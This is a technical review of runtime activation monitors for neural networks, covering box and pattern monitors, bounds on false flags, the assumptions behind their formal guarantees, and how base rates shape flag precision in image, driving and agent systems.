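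Exact coincidences are rare in a layer with hundreds of neurons, but near-coincidences can be common. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. Li and colleagues scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the nearest class average, adjusted for how the recorded activations spread and correlate. The score's AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen novel input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. Because the network has no class for dogs, every dog that such a monitor accepts is a wrong prediction that goes unflagged.

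This happens because the network learned features that separate cats from trucks and aeroplanes, and those features also fit dogs. The training task did not require the network to represent the difference between cats and dogs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a related result for an idealised network that keeps only the information it needs to predict the label. If all training images come from a single domain, such as one type of medical scan, this network discards the features that identify the domain because they carry no information about the label. Real networks also keep information they do not need, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than what any given layer contains.

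Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the information needed to detect novel images is missing from a network's activations. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they trained a classifier on the activations of both familiar and novel images. A monitor can't be trained this way, because the novel inputs aren't available in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder novel images from the familiar ones. For one of the largest vision models they tested, its AUROC was still more than 5% short of perfect. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses the same layer's activations, but their classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might have found differences that it missed.

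Training the layer differently can change this limit. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term "feature collapse" for when a network maps novel inputs to the same region of activation space as familiar ones. In its experiment, novel and familiar inputs overlapped in an ordinary network but not in one trained with a constraint on the activation space.

For many errors, the layer may still contain the information needed to classify the input correctly, but the last step of the network uses it poorly. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) divides an image classifier into an encoder, which produces the activations, and a head, which turns them into a class. It attributes 61 misclassifications to the encoder and 84 to the head. This split is uncertain because, with a different dividing point, the method attributed more errors to the head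 even when the researchers had deliberately damaged the encoder. If the diagnosis is roughly right, a monitor trained on examples of errors could find a signal in this layer that a box does not use.

### How often a correct prediction falls outside the box

The false flag in the table is no freak event, and a short calculation shows how often to expect one. Take one neuron and n recorded values, and add the value from a new, correctly classified input of the same class. Assume that the n + 1 values are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, and that no two are equal. Each value is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new one is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). It is the smallest with the same probability. The new value therefore falls outside the recorded range with probability

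2/(n + 1).

A box over d neurons raises a flag if at least one of them is out of range. The probability of this is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so a single box flags at most

2d/(n + 1)

of the correct predictions for its class. The neurons don't have to be independent, and the formula makes no assumption about the shape of their distributions. It gives an average over the training sets one might have drawn, so a particular monitor can do somewhat better or worse.

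MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, and the pattern monitor described earlier reads 40 neurons. A single box over those 40 neurons would flag at most 80/6,001 of correct predictions, or about 1.3%. The rate would be nearly the same if the neurons were independent, but 0.03% if they all went out of range together.

For B's box in the small network, with two neurons and five recorded vectors, the bound is 4/6, or about 67%, so false alarms could be common.

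Traffic signs lie between these extremes. The German collection that Henzinger and colleagues used has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, an average of about 912 per class. For a layer of 84 neurons, the bound is 168/913, or 18%. To guarantee at most 1%, a designer would need 16,799 correctly classified images per class. Henzinger and colleagues did find that the traffic-sign classes had too few images for their monitor, so they used fewer clusters and enlarged every box by 10%.

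Enlarging boxes removes false flags of this kind but does not catch silent errors. Raising B's first limit from 0.04 to 0.05 would remove the false flag in the second row of the table, but the error in the first row would still be inside the box.

The bound applies only to correct predictions, because activations from wrong predictions need not be exchangeable with the recorded activations from correct ones. A monitor's flag is evidence of an error only to the extent that errors fall outside the box more often than correct predictions do.

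### What breaks the calculation

The weakest assumption is exchangeability. The network's weights were fitted to the training images but not to the new ones, so the two sets of activations can differ even if the images come from the same source. In the last hidden layer, long training tends to pull the activations of all training images in a class towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that this happens reliably on training data in many settings but not on test data. Boxes around tightly packed training activations will then be too small for new images, and the monitor will flag more correct predictions than the bound allows.

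A designer can avoid this by recording activations from labelled images not used in training. The network has then been trained on neither these images nor the new ones, so their activations follow the same distribution if the images come from the same source. However, held-out sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so n falls and the bound rises.

Covariate shift also breaks exchangeability, and held-out images from the original source don't fix this. If the training images were all taken in daylight and the new ones at dusk, every neuron's values may shift, and the monitor can flag most inputs even though the network still classifies them correctly.

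Clustering raises the bound because each box is built from fewer vectors. Suppose the monitor splits a class into k clusters, and new inputs fall into them in proportion to their size. A cluster with half the class's vectors has about twice the bound but receives half the inputs, so every cluster contributes about 2d/n and the total is roughly 2dk/n. For the digit example, three boxes per class raise the bound from 1.3% to 4%, and ten raise it to 13%. The actual false-flag rate can be lower, because a vector that misses its own cluster's box may fall inside another. Clustering reduces the empty space where wrong predictions can go unflagged, but it causes more false flags.

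ReLU neurons violate the assumption that no two values are equal, because many of their values are exactly zero. This helps the designer, because if a neuron's lowest recorded value is zero, a new value can fall outside the recorded range only by exceeding the maximum. If that is true of all 40 neurons in the digit example, the bound halves to about 0.7%. With ties, 2/(n + 1) is an upper limit on the probability for a neuron rather than its exact value.

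### Watching an earlier layer, or several

A network computes each layer from the one before it, so an earlier layer can distinguish every pair of inputs that a later layer can, and sometimes more. The inputs (0.8, 0.1) and (1.0, 0) produce the same vector at the watched layer, but a monitor that instead put a box around B's five training inputs would accept the first and flag the second.

That input box would flag the silent error in the table, because 0.211 is just above the highest recorded second coordinate, 0.2. But it would also flag the correctly classified input, whose first coordinate of 0.583 is just below the lowest recorded one, 0.6. A further problem in realistic networks is that early layers have not yet separated the classes, so the ranges for one class are wide and overlap with those of the others. These layers also often contain far more values, which raises d.

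According to the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, the published methods mostly do not specify which layer to monitor or how to handle inputs that look familiar but are misclassified.

The box monitor accepts a prediction only if every watched layer accepts it, so adding a layer can add flags but never remove them. Henzinger and colleagues tested every combination of the last three hidden layers on MNIST. As they added layers, the number of flags rose, and most of the new flags fell on wrong predictions. The last layer alone was enough when the network had learned most of the digits, but when it had learned only a few, no single layer matched the combination.

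That result almost entirely reflects novelty. The networks classified 99% of the test images from known digits correctly, so nearly all the wrong predictions came from digits they had never learned.

Later work on novelty supports the idea that different layers are sensitive to different things. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored every layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Early layers detected corrupted images well, while later layers tended to be best for novel classes. Picking the best layer for each test set in hindsight raised the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.903 for novel images similar to the training data and from 0.912 to 0.960 for very different ones. Without that hindsight, which a designer wouldn't have, their best method for combining all the layers reached only 0.851 and 0.890, worse than using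 the network's output alone.

The benefit also depends on how the network was trained. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found in *Mysteries of the Deep* that a single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one at detecting novelty. Combining a few well-chosen layers helped considerably with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For one version of CLIP, it reduced the share of novel images accepted from 42% to 31%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Combining layers changed little for vision transformers trained as ordinary classifiers, which are closer to the networks that activation monitors are usually used on.

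A layer can reveal covariate shift and still be a poor predictor of errors. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) shows that classifiers built on intermediate layers often remain more accurate under shift than those built on the last hidden layer. Fog or noise can thus change an early layer's activations enough for a monitor to detect, while the activations keep the information about the class. A monitor on such a layer would often flag correct predictions.

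For errors, the most direct evidence comes from object detectors, and mainly concerns objects they miss. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) trained a monitor to predict from a camera detector's activations whether the detector had missed an object in the image. It compared a version that reads four layers with earlier monitors that read only the last one. The four-layer version had the highest AUROC for both detectors and both driving datasets. With one detector, for example, it scored 0.842 against 0.793 on the first dataset and 0.716 against 0.697 on the second. The monitors also differed in design, so the extra layers may not account for all of the gain. A higher AUROC also didn't always mean fewer missed errors. With the other detector on the first dataset, the four-layer monitor failed to flag 21% of the images with errors at its chosen threshold, compared with 6% for a last-layer monitor.

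The most useful layer varied with the data. The monitor gave most weight to the second of the four layers on one dataset and to the third on the other. It gave the first layer almost no weight on either. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) found a different pattern in a detector that uses laser scans instead of camera images. Its early and middle layers contained most of the information about missed objects, and adding a later layer made the monitor worse.

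Both monitors learned from labelled examples of errors, which a box monitor doesn't do. In an experiment by Yatbaz and colleagues, training on such examples helped far more than changing which layers the monitor used. They first scored each laser scan by how far its activations were from those of the 50 most similar error-free training scans, a measure of familiarity much like the one behind activation monitors. This score detected missed objects with an AUROC of 0.617. A monitor trained on labelled errors, using the same three layers and the same single scan, reached 0.679. Dropping the late layer raised this to 0.686, and adding the three preceding scans raised it to 0.704.

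## What the formal guarantees say and what they assume

Monitors that use boxes or patterns are simple enough that their designers can prove statements about them, which is harder to do for a monitor that learns from examples of errors. The designers present these proofs as a reason to use such monitors in safety-critical systems. Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their box monitor that both follow in a few steps from how it works.

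### Inputs the monitor was built from

The first proposition is that the monitor accepts the network's prediction on every input used to build the monitor. If the network correctly assigned an input x to class y during construction, the designer recorded x's watched vector v and drew one of the boxes for class y around a cluster that includes v. When x arrives again in operation, the network computes the same v and predicts the same y, so the monitor finds v in that box and raises no flag.

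The proof assumes that the network has not changed and its arithmetic gives identical results. Each limit of a tight box comes from a recorded vector, so a rounding difference between two processors could push that vector just outside. The box monitor in the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues widens each range by a small constant at both ends, which would absorb such differences.

Henzinger and colleagues introduce the proposition by saying that the monitor never rejects a training input. This is slightly too broad, because the monitor records only correctly classified inputs. If the network misclassifies a training input, the monitor may flag the prediction or accept it.

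### If the abstraction has converged

The second proposition concerns new inputs and relies on the strong assumption that the abstraction has converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it. Under this assumption, the monitor accepts every correct prediction, so if it flags a prediction, the input does not belong to the predicted class.

To prove the first half, suppose the network correctly assigns a new input to class y. If the designer added this input to the construction data, the abstraction of y would have to contain the input's vector. But the abstraction has converged, so adding the input does not enlarge it. The vector was therefore already inside, and the monitor accepts the prediction. The second half, that any prediction the monitor flags is incorrect, is the contrapositive of the first.

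With a converged abstraction, flag precision would be 100%. Henzinger and colleagues conclude that false flags occur only before convergence and indicate a need for more training data. The proposition covers errors of any kind, so a flagged input might belong to a novel class or to a known class that the network misclassified, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign.

### Why silence does not prove a prediction correct

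The converse, that every prediction the monitor accepts is correct, is false. The silent error from the previous section is a counterexample, since its vector (0.02, 0.35) lies inside B's box but its true class is A. More training data cannot exclude this vector, even after convergence, because further inputs of class B can only enlarge the box or leave it unchanged.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside the abstraction need not belong to the class, and suggest running a second novelty detector in parallel. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) instead builds additional boxes from the network's wrong predictions. If a vector lies in both kinds of box, the monitor reports uncertainty. According to the paper, the two kinds might overlap a lot because the boxes are too coarse or because the network separates the classes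 badly.

An input can differ from the training data without the monitor raising an alarm. In the two-neuron network, the input (3, −1) produces the vector (0, 0.30), the same vector as the training input (0.8, 0.1), so the monitor accepts it. The first neuron's weighted sum for (3, −1) is −1.4, far below any that occurred for class B in training, but the ReLU replaces it with 0.

Yahiaoui and colleagues record the values before the ReLU, which would expose this input. They also describe which inputs a box accepts. In a ReLU network, these inputs form a union of convex pieces, which may be scattered even though the box is a single block in activation space. The number of pieces can double with each watched neuron whose range includes both negative and positive values.

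### Whether an abstraction can converge

If a neuron's values vary continuously, a later input can nearly always exceed the largest value recorded so far. The bound of 2d/(n + 1) on false flags from the previous section shrinks as the number of recorded inputs n grows, but never reaches zero. The number of digital images is finite, so each neuron does have a largest and a smallest value. To rule out false flags, the designer would have to record images that produce both values for every neuron, and could not tell from the data whether this had happened.

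In principle, pattern monitors always converge. A layer of 40 neurons has only about a trillion possible patterns, so the stored set must eventually stop growing. But there is no guarantee that a training set of 60,000 images is large enough to reach that point.

In an extra experiment, Henzinger and colleagues simulate convergence by building the boxes from both the training images and the test images of the known classes, then running the monitor on the whole test set. The false flags disappear, but the first proposition already guarantees this because every correctly classified test image is now an input the monitor was built from. The result is therefore no evidence that the boxes would accept new images.

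In many of the experiment's runs, the monitor detected almost as many novel inputs with the larger boxes as with the original ones. In those runs, enlarging the boxes to cover another test set's worth of familiar images therefore brought few additional novel images inside them.

Convergence can also make a monitor useless. Suppose that correctly classified inputs of class B can produce every vector for which the network predicts B, which in the two-neuron network means every vector with n₁ < 0.6n₂. If the values have no upper limit, the tightest box around this region contains every vector the layer can produce, so the converged monitor would never flag a prediction of B. The second proposition would still be true, but only because it would have no flags to apply to.

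Some monitors are clearly far from convergence. In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on medical exam questions and put boxes around its activations, widening each box by 0.2 standard deviations at both ends of every dimension. The monitor still flagged 64% of reworded medical questions, and 77% when they had trained the model to give reworded questions similar activations.

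With the second model, they then widened the boxes until the monitor flagged only 3% of the reworded questions. The anatomy questions count as out-of-distribution in this experiment, and the share of them that the monitor flagged fell from 99% to 55%. Unlike on the image datasets, accepting more of the familiar inputs meant detecting far fewer of the out-of-distribution ones.

Designers can respond by updating the monitor during operation. Lukina and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a distance from the cluster centre, ask a person to label each flagged input, and use the labels to adjust the monitor. This can correct false flags, but the person sees only flagged inputs and so cannot correct wrong predictions that the monitor accepts.

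### What finite data can support instead

A designer who cannot show that the abstraction has converged can still estimate how far it is from converging. If the monitor accepts all of 10,000 new, correctly classified inputs drawn independently from the conditions of use, the designer can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than about 0.03% of correct predictions in those conditions.

That figure limits false flags and does not cover wrong predictions inside the boxes. For those, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose a statistical guarantee for each box. It would take the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate in this box is at most ε". One of the tools they suggest is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true one. If m labelled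 inputs fall in a box and the network gets a share p of them wrong, the inequality gives

ε = p + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With 1,000 inputs, 10 errors and 95% confidence, ε is about 4.9%, of which 3.9 percentage points come from the limited sample. The labelled inputs must be separate from those used to build the box and must come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation.

Unlike the two propositions, this guarantee concerns the predictions a monitor accepts. It is also weaker, since it allows some errors and could itself fail with probability δ. Bensalem and colleagues argue that guaranteeing no failures is infeasible because the environment is too uncertain. They leave to future work how to combine the guarantees for single boxes into one for the whole network.

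### The "sure guarantee"

In their 2018 paper on pattern monitors, Cheng and colleagues claim that when the monitor reports an unseen pattern, "the occurrence is always genuine". This claim does not depend on convergence. They call it a sure guarantee and contrast it with an "almost sure" one, which holds with probability 1 and which they consider the best that statistical methods can offer.

The claim follows from the construction, because a pattern outside the stored set must differ from every recorded pattern of the class in more than γ positions. This is true of any input, including rare events nobody planned for. The authors argue that this guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify, because data from the road will probably differ from the test data, which would undermine any claim based on probabilities.

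The monitor guarantees only that a flagged pattern is missing from the stored set of the predicted class. The same pattern may have occurred in training for another class, or for an image that the network misclassified. The guarantee holds for any γ, even a badly chosen one. At γ = 0, the stop-sign monitor flagged about a third of the validation images. Their patterns were all missing from the stored set, although the network had classified most of the images correctly.

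Cheng and colleagues treat a prediction with an unseen pattern as doubtful because of how often flagged validation images were misclassified. They say in a footnote that this share carries over to operation only if the distribution does not shift. So the guarantee that a pattern is unseen requires no assumptions about the distribution, but the conclusion a driver or passenger would care about, that the prediction is doubtful, depends on one.

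### Monitors that provably ignore small changes

Pattern and box monitors can flag an input that differs only trivially from a training image. Chih-Hong Cheng, first author on the 2018 paper, encountered this on a laboratory race track, where tiny changes in daylight set off false alarms. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng addresses this by building the monitor from a small neighbourhood around each training input instead of the input alone.

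The designer chooses a limit Δ and assumes that each input value may change by up to Δ in either direction. The software works through the network layer by layer and calculates, for every watched neuron, lower and upper bounds that hold for all such changes. For a box monitor, it widens the box to include these bounds. For a pattern monitor, it stores a 1 if the whole range is above the threshold, a 0 if none of it is, and both values if the range crosses the threshold.

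In the two-neuron network, the training input (0.6, 0.2) of class B has the watched vector (0.04, 0.30). With Δ = 0.04, the first neuron, which has weights −0.2 and 0.8, can change by at most 0.04 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.04. The second, which has weights 0.3 and 0.6, can change by at most 0.036. Allowing for these changes at all five training inputs enlarges B's box from [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39] to [0, 0.08] × [0.234, 0.426]. The original box flagged the correct prediction on (0.583, 0.208), but the enlarged box does not. This is guaranteed because both coordinates of that input are within 0.04 of (0.6, 0.2).

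The paper's lemma states the general result that if the monitor flags an input, no training input lies within Δ of it in every coordinate. A flag is therefore more informative than under the sure guarantee, because it establishes a minimum distance from all the training data. The designer can also apply Δ to the values of an intermediate layer, but the lemma then no longer refers to a change in the image that a person could picture.

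Cheng tested the method on a network that computes waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. A false alarm was a flag raised while the vehicle was within its operational design domain. The best standard monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of inputs, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125%. The robust version detected departures from the domain, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, at roughly the same rate as the standard monitor.

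The evaluation was preliminary, and the paper gives no detection rates. At ten images per second, which the 2023 tutorial uses as a realistic example, a false-alarm rate of 0.125% would still mean a false alarm every 80 seconds on average. The test did not measure whether the waypoints were wrong when the monitor raised a flag.

Some of the monitors had no false alarms but hardly raised any flags. The paper doesn't explain why, but loose bounds are an obvious possible cause. The calculated bounds must cover the worst case, and they tend to become looser with every layer. If they become loose enough, the box covers nearly everything, or the pattern monitor stores both values for most bits.

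### Errors close to the training data

The lemma holds whether or not the network's prediction is correct. If the network misclassifies an input within Δ of a training image, the monitor provably misses the error. Small adversarial changes to training images can cause such errors.

This follows because Cheng's monitor keeps one abstraction for all the training data and does not check the predicted class. A waypoint network has no classes to check, but a classifier monitored this way would have the same problem. Suppose the input (0.54, 0.46) to the two-neuron network has true class A. It is within 0.04 of the class-A training input (0.5, 0.5), but the network predicts B, by 0.376 to 0.374. Its watched vector is (0.26, 0.438). A monitor with one box for all the data must accept it. A monitor with a robust box for each class would compare it with B's box, where 0.26 is far above the limit of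 0.08, and flag it.

Using a separate abstraction for each class therefore weakens the guarantee in a useful way. The monitor is guaranteed to accept an input only if it is close to a recorded training input of the class that the network predicts. If a small change to an input changes the predicted class, the monitor can flag the altered input, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

Cheng's construction also includes every training input, whether or not the network handles it correctly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, points out that training sets often contain misclassified examples. For the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, a monitor built this way would provably accept all 127 training errors, along with any other errors within Δ of them. If those images were left out, the monitor would no longer be guaranteed to accept them, but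 it might still do so because their vectors could fall inside the abstraction.

### A proof that relies on silence

A monitor's silence can guarantee a property of the network's output if the designer has first proved that property for everything inside the abstraction. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, using a network developed by Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation. They recorded the ranges of neurons near the output on images from a stretch of German motorway, then tried to prove that no combination of values within those ranges could lead to a specified dangerous output. In operation, a monitor checks that the values stay within the ranges, so a successful proof applies whenever the monitor is silent.

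They proved that the network could not suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but could not prove that it would never suggest going straight on at such a bend. The ranges alone often allowed too many combinations of neuron values, so in some cases they also recorded the differences between the values of neighbouring neurons.

The proof also assumes that a second, small network always correctly recognises whether an image shows a road bending to the right. The researchers trained this network to do so from the same neurons, because a formula cannot easily describe which images show such a bend. If the network misses some right-hand bends, the proof does not cover those images.

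In a classifier, a proof of this kind shows which class the network will predict, which may not be the true class. Everywhere in B's original box, the score for B exceeds the score for A by at least 0.6 × 0.27 − 0.04 = 0.122, so the network always predicts B there, including for the silent error at (0.02, 0.35), whose true class is A. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that extracts rules from neuron activations, can similarly find patterns for which the network provably always predicts the same class. The steering proof is more useful because it combines the output with a fact about the road. Steering far to the left on a right-hand bend is wrong whatever else is in the image, so the proof rules out one specific error as long as both premises hold.

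## How often a flagged prediction is wrong

Researchers have to use labelled data to measure how often flagged predictions are wrong, even when a monitor is guaranteed to flag only new patterns. The result depends on the network and its inputs as well as on the monitor.

### Precision, recall and Bayes' rule

Flag precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and error recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor flags. A monitor can do well on one and badly on the other. If it flags a single prediction and that prediction is wrong, its precision is 100% but its recall is close to zero. If it flags everything, its recall is 100% but its precision equals the base rate, the share of all predictions that are wrong.

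To connect the two, we also need the false-alarm rate, the share of correct predictions that the monitor flags. Write π for the base rate, r for error recall and a for the false-alarm rate. Out of N predictions, πN are wrong, and the monitor flags rπN of them. It also flags a(1 − π)N correct ones. Therefore

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a).

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to see what drives the result if we divide the flagged errors by the false alarms:

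flagged errors / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × r/a.

The first factor depends only on how often the network is wrong. The second measures how much more likely the monitor is to flag an error than a correct prediction.

The monitor SelfChecker raises an alarm when most of the layers it watches indicate a different class from the one predicted. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) quotes its published results on popular image datasets, in which it raised alarms on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones, a ratio r/a of about 30. At those rates, its precision is 88% if the network gets 20% of its predictions wrong, 61% if it gets 5% wrong, 23% if it gets 1% wrong, and 3% if it gets 0.1% wrong.

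### The digit monitor, recalculated

The 2018 experiments by Cheng and colleagues used small networks and are mainly of historical interest now, but they show how precision and recall change as the abstraction widens. Their digit classifier misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. For each margin γ, the paper reports the share of images flagged and the share of flagged images that were misclassified (precision), but not error recall.

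The paper's percentages correspond to whole numbers of images if the validation set was MNIST's standard test set of 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 119. The counts, recall and false-alarm rates below are recalculated on that assumption, and only the precision figures come directly from the paper.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged errors | Flag precision (reported) | Error recall (calculated) | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
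|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

Precision triples from the first row to the last, while recall falls by more than three quarters. At γ = 2, a flagged prediction is about 27 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, but the monitor still accepts 100 of the 119 errors. The error rate among accepted predictions is then 1.01%, only slightly below the network's 1.19% without a monitor, whereas at γ = 0 it is 0.40%.

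### Eleven flags on stop signs

The highest precision in the paper, 54.54%, comes from the monitor for stop signs at γ = 3. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many images this percentage is based on. The smallest validation set consistent with all their percentages has 240 images, if we allow for their sometimes truncating percentages instead of rounding them.

| γ | Images flagged (reported) | Flag precision (reported) | Counts if there were 240 images |
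|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 79 flagged, 8 wrong |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 36 flagged, 7 wrong |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 17 flagged, 7 wrong |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 11 flagged, 6 wrong |

With 240 images, the 54.54% would be 6 errors out of 11 flags. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval is 23.4% to 83.3%, so most flags could mark wrong predictions, or most could be false alarms. Multiples of 240 fit the percentages equally well. With 480 images, the count would be 12 out of 22 and the interval would be 32% to 76%.

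Widening seems to have reduced error detection much less in this monitor than in the digit monitor. Between γ = 0 and γ = 3, it eliminated 66 of the monitor's 71 false alarms but only 2 of its 8 flagged errors. The monitor's recall is unknown, because the paper's 3.27% error rate is for the whole traffic-sign network, not for the images this monitor checked. But recall at γ = 3 is at most 75%, whatever the size of the validation set, because the monitor missed 2 of the 8 errors it had flagged at γ = 0.

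### Choosing γ by precision

Cheng and colleagues widen the comfort zone until flags tend to coincide with errors. They reject γ = 0 for the stop sign because the monitor flagged far more images than the network was likely to have misclassified. They also treat a low flag rate as an advantage, noting that the digit monitor at γ = 2 would raise no flag on 99.4% of inputs.

The rule depends only on precision, which rose with every step in both experiments, so it gives no reason to stop widening before the flags have almost disappeared. But widening also removes flags from wrong predictions. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 2 removes 141 flags from the digit monitor, and 25 of them were on wrong predictions, which is 18%, or about fifteen times the base rate.

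The best choice of γ depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. Suppose it is c times as bad. The step from γ = 0 to γ = 1 avoids 527 false alarms but misses 38 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if c is below about 14. The next step avoids 116 false alarms but misses 25 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 4.6. For a nuisance warning on a dashboard, γ = 2 could be the right choice. If a missed error can cause a collision and a false alarm only makes the car slow down briefly, c is probably far higher than 14, and the designer should prefer γ = 0.

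A smaller problem is that the reported precision of the chosen γ comes from the same validation images used to compare the values of γ. Picking the best of several noisy figures tends to pick one that is too high, and a precision based on 11 flags is very noisy. A second labelled set would give an unbiased figure.

### Same monitor, different precision

Bayes' rule shows how much the share of flagged predictions that are wrong depends on Cheng and colleagues' condition that the distribution does not shift in operation. This example applies the digit monitor at γ = 2 to 10,000 predictions in four invented situations.

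| Situation | Wrong predictions | Flagged errors | False alarms | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in validation | 119 | 19 | 41 | 32% |
| Easier images, 0.2% wrong | 20 | 3 | 41 | 7% |
| Harder images, 5% wrong | 500 | 80 | 39 | 67% |
| As in validation, but 1,000 images are dimmer | 119 | 19 | 235 | 7% |

In the second and third rows, recall and the false-alarm rate are the same as in validation, and only the base rate of errors differs. Precision falls to 7% when the network makes fewer errors and rises to 67% when it makes more. A developer who sees precision climb over several months should therefore check whether the network has got worse before concluding that the monitor has improved.

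The last row shows a burst of harmless covariate shift. The network is as accurate on the dimmer images as on the others, but their activations are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 20% of the correct predictions on them. This adds about 200 false alarms, far more than the 19 flagged errors. Even if the monitor also caught all 12 or so errors among the dimmer images, precision would reach only 11%. The base rate of errors is unchanged, so a developer who tracked only the network's accuracy would not anticipate the drop in precision.

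Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how the base rate affects precision on real data, though with a much simpler detector than a network monitor. Their detector scans the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves and treats each as a sign of an economic announcement. Official calendars show which announcements took place. Precision was 100% on dates when every candidate was a real announcement, 91% where 82% were real, and 18% where about 10% were real. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% for the third setting, whereas averaging the first two results would have given about 95%.

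The first setting also shows how a test can hide a bad false-alarm rate. If every candidate is real, false alarms are impossible, so even a detector that accepts everything scores 100%. Tests of network monitors have the same weakness when researchers fill the test set with errors.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on activation monitors often omit either precision or the base rate, so some of the figures below again have to be calculated. Pinconschi and colleagues had a related problem comparing monitors, because the tools' code computed measures with the same name differently.

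Yatbaz and colleagues report enough data to calculate the precision (the share of flagged scans that contain an error) of their monitor for missed objects in laser scans. The object detector missed something in 918 of 6,019 test scans, or 15%. At its default threshold, their best monitor, a learned one, flagged 66% of those scans and 37% of the others, so its precision was about 24%. A simpler score, based on distance from familiar activations, also caught 66% of the scans with errors but flagged about half of the rest, for a precision of about 19%. If the learned monitor's threshold is lowered until it catches 95% of the scans with errors, it also flags 76% of the rest, and its precision drops to 18%, hardly better than the 15% expected from flagging scans at random. The researchers recommend using the monitor only alongside other evidence.

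For camera images, Keser and Knoll report the share of errors missed and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Calculated from these figures, the precision of their four-layer monitor was about 62% at 80% recall with one detector on the KITTI driving dataset. The paper does not report how many images contained errors, so we cannot tell how much better than chance this is.

The figures for the other detector on the same dataset look too good. The last-layer monitor that missed only 6% of the images with errors would have had a precision of 96%. But its AUROC was 0.891, which at that recall means it flagged at least 5% of the error-free images. A precision of 96% is then possible only if at least 59% of all the images contained a missed object. Yet Keser and Knoll explain the results for this detector by saying that it made few errors. Either errors were in fact common or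 the F1 score does not refer to the errors alone, and without a reported base rate we can't tell which.

A flagging rule has higher precision on a test set with an increased share of errors than it would in normal use. *Prophecy* presents a tool that can learn rules for flagging wrong predictions, and tests one on CLIP, which labelled 5,173 photographs of cars and trucks with 98.12% accuracy. To provide enough errors to learn from, the experiment used all 97 misclassified photographs but only 400 correct ones. The reported precision of 36.36% and recall of 8.16% correspond to 11 flags, 4 of them on errors, in a test set with 49 wrong and 100 correct predictions. Flagging at random would have given a precision of 33%. At the full collection's error rate of 1.9%, the same rule would have a precision of about 2%. A rule for a digit classifier did better, with 80% precision and 30% recall, although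 the paper does not give the share of errors in that test.

The highest recent precision comes from a monitor for language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) recorded a model's activations while it successfully handled airline and retail customer requests, and flagged runs whose activations were too far from the average of those recordings. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the monitor had a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 55.6%. But the agent failed in 144 of the 165 runs, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 87%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 23% if 5% of runs failed and 5% if 1% did. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs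 for human review, not replace it.

In some systems, unfamiliar activations give almost no information about errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. The paper counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path or caused a collision that the human had avoided. VAD failed in 31.4% of cases. The paper scored each case by how improbable its activations were, given the training data. Average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 31.2% for one set of activations and 32.0% for another, while a random score would get about 31.4%.

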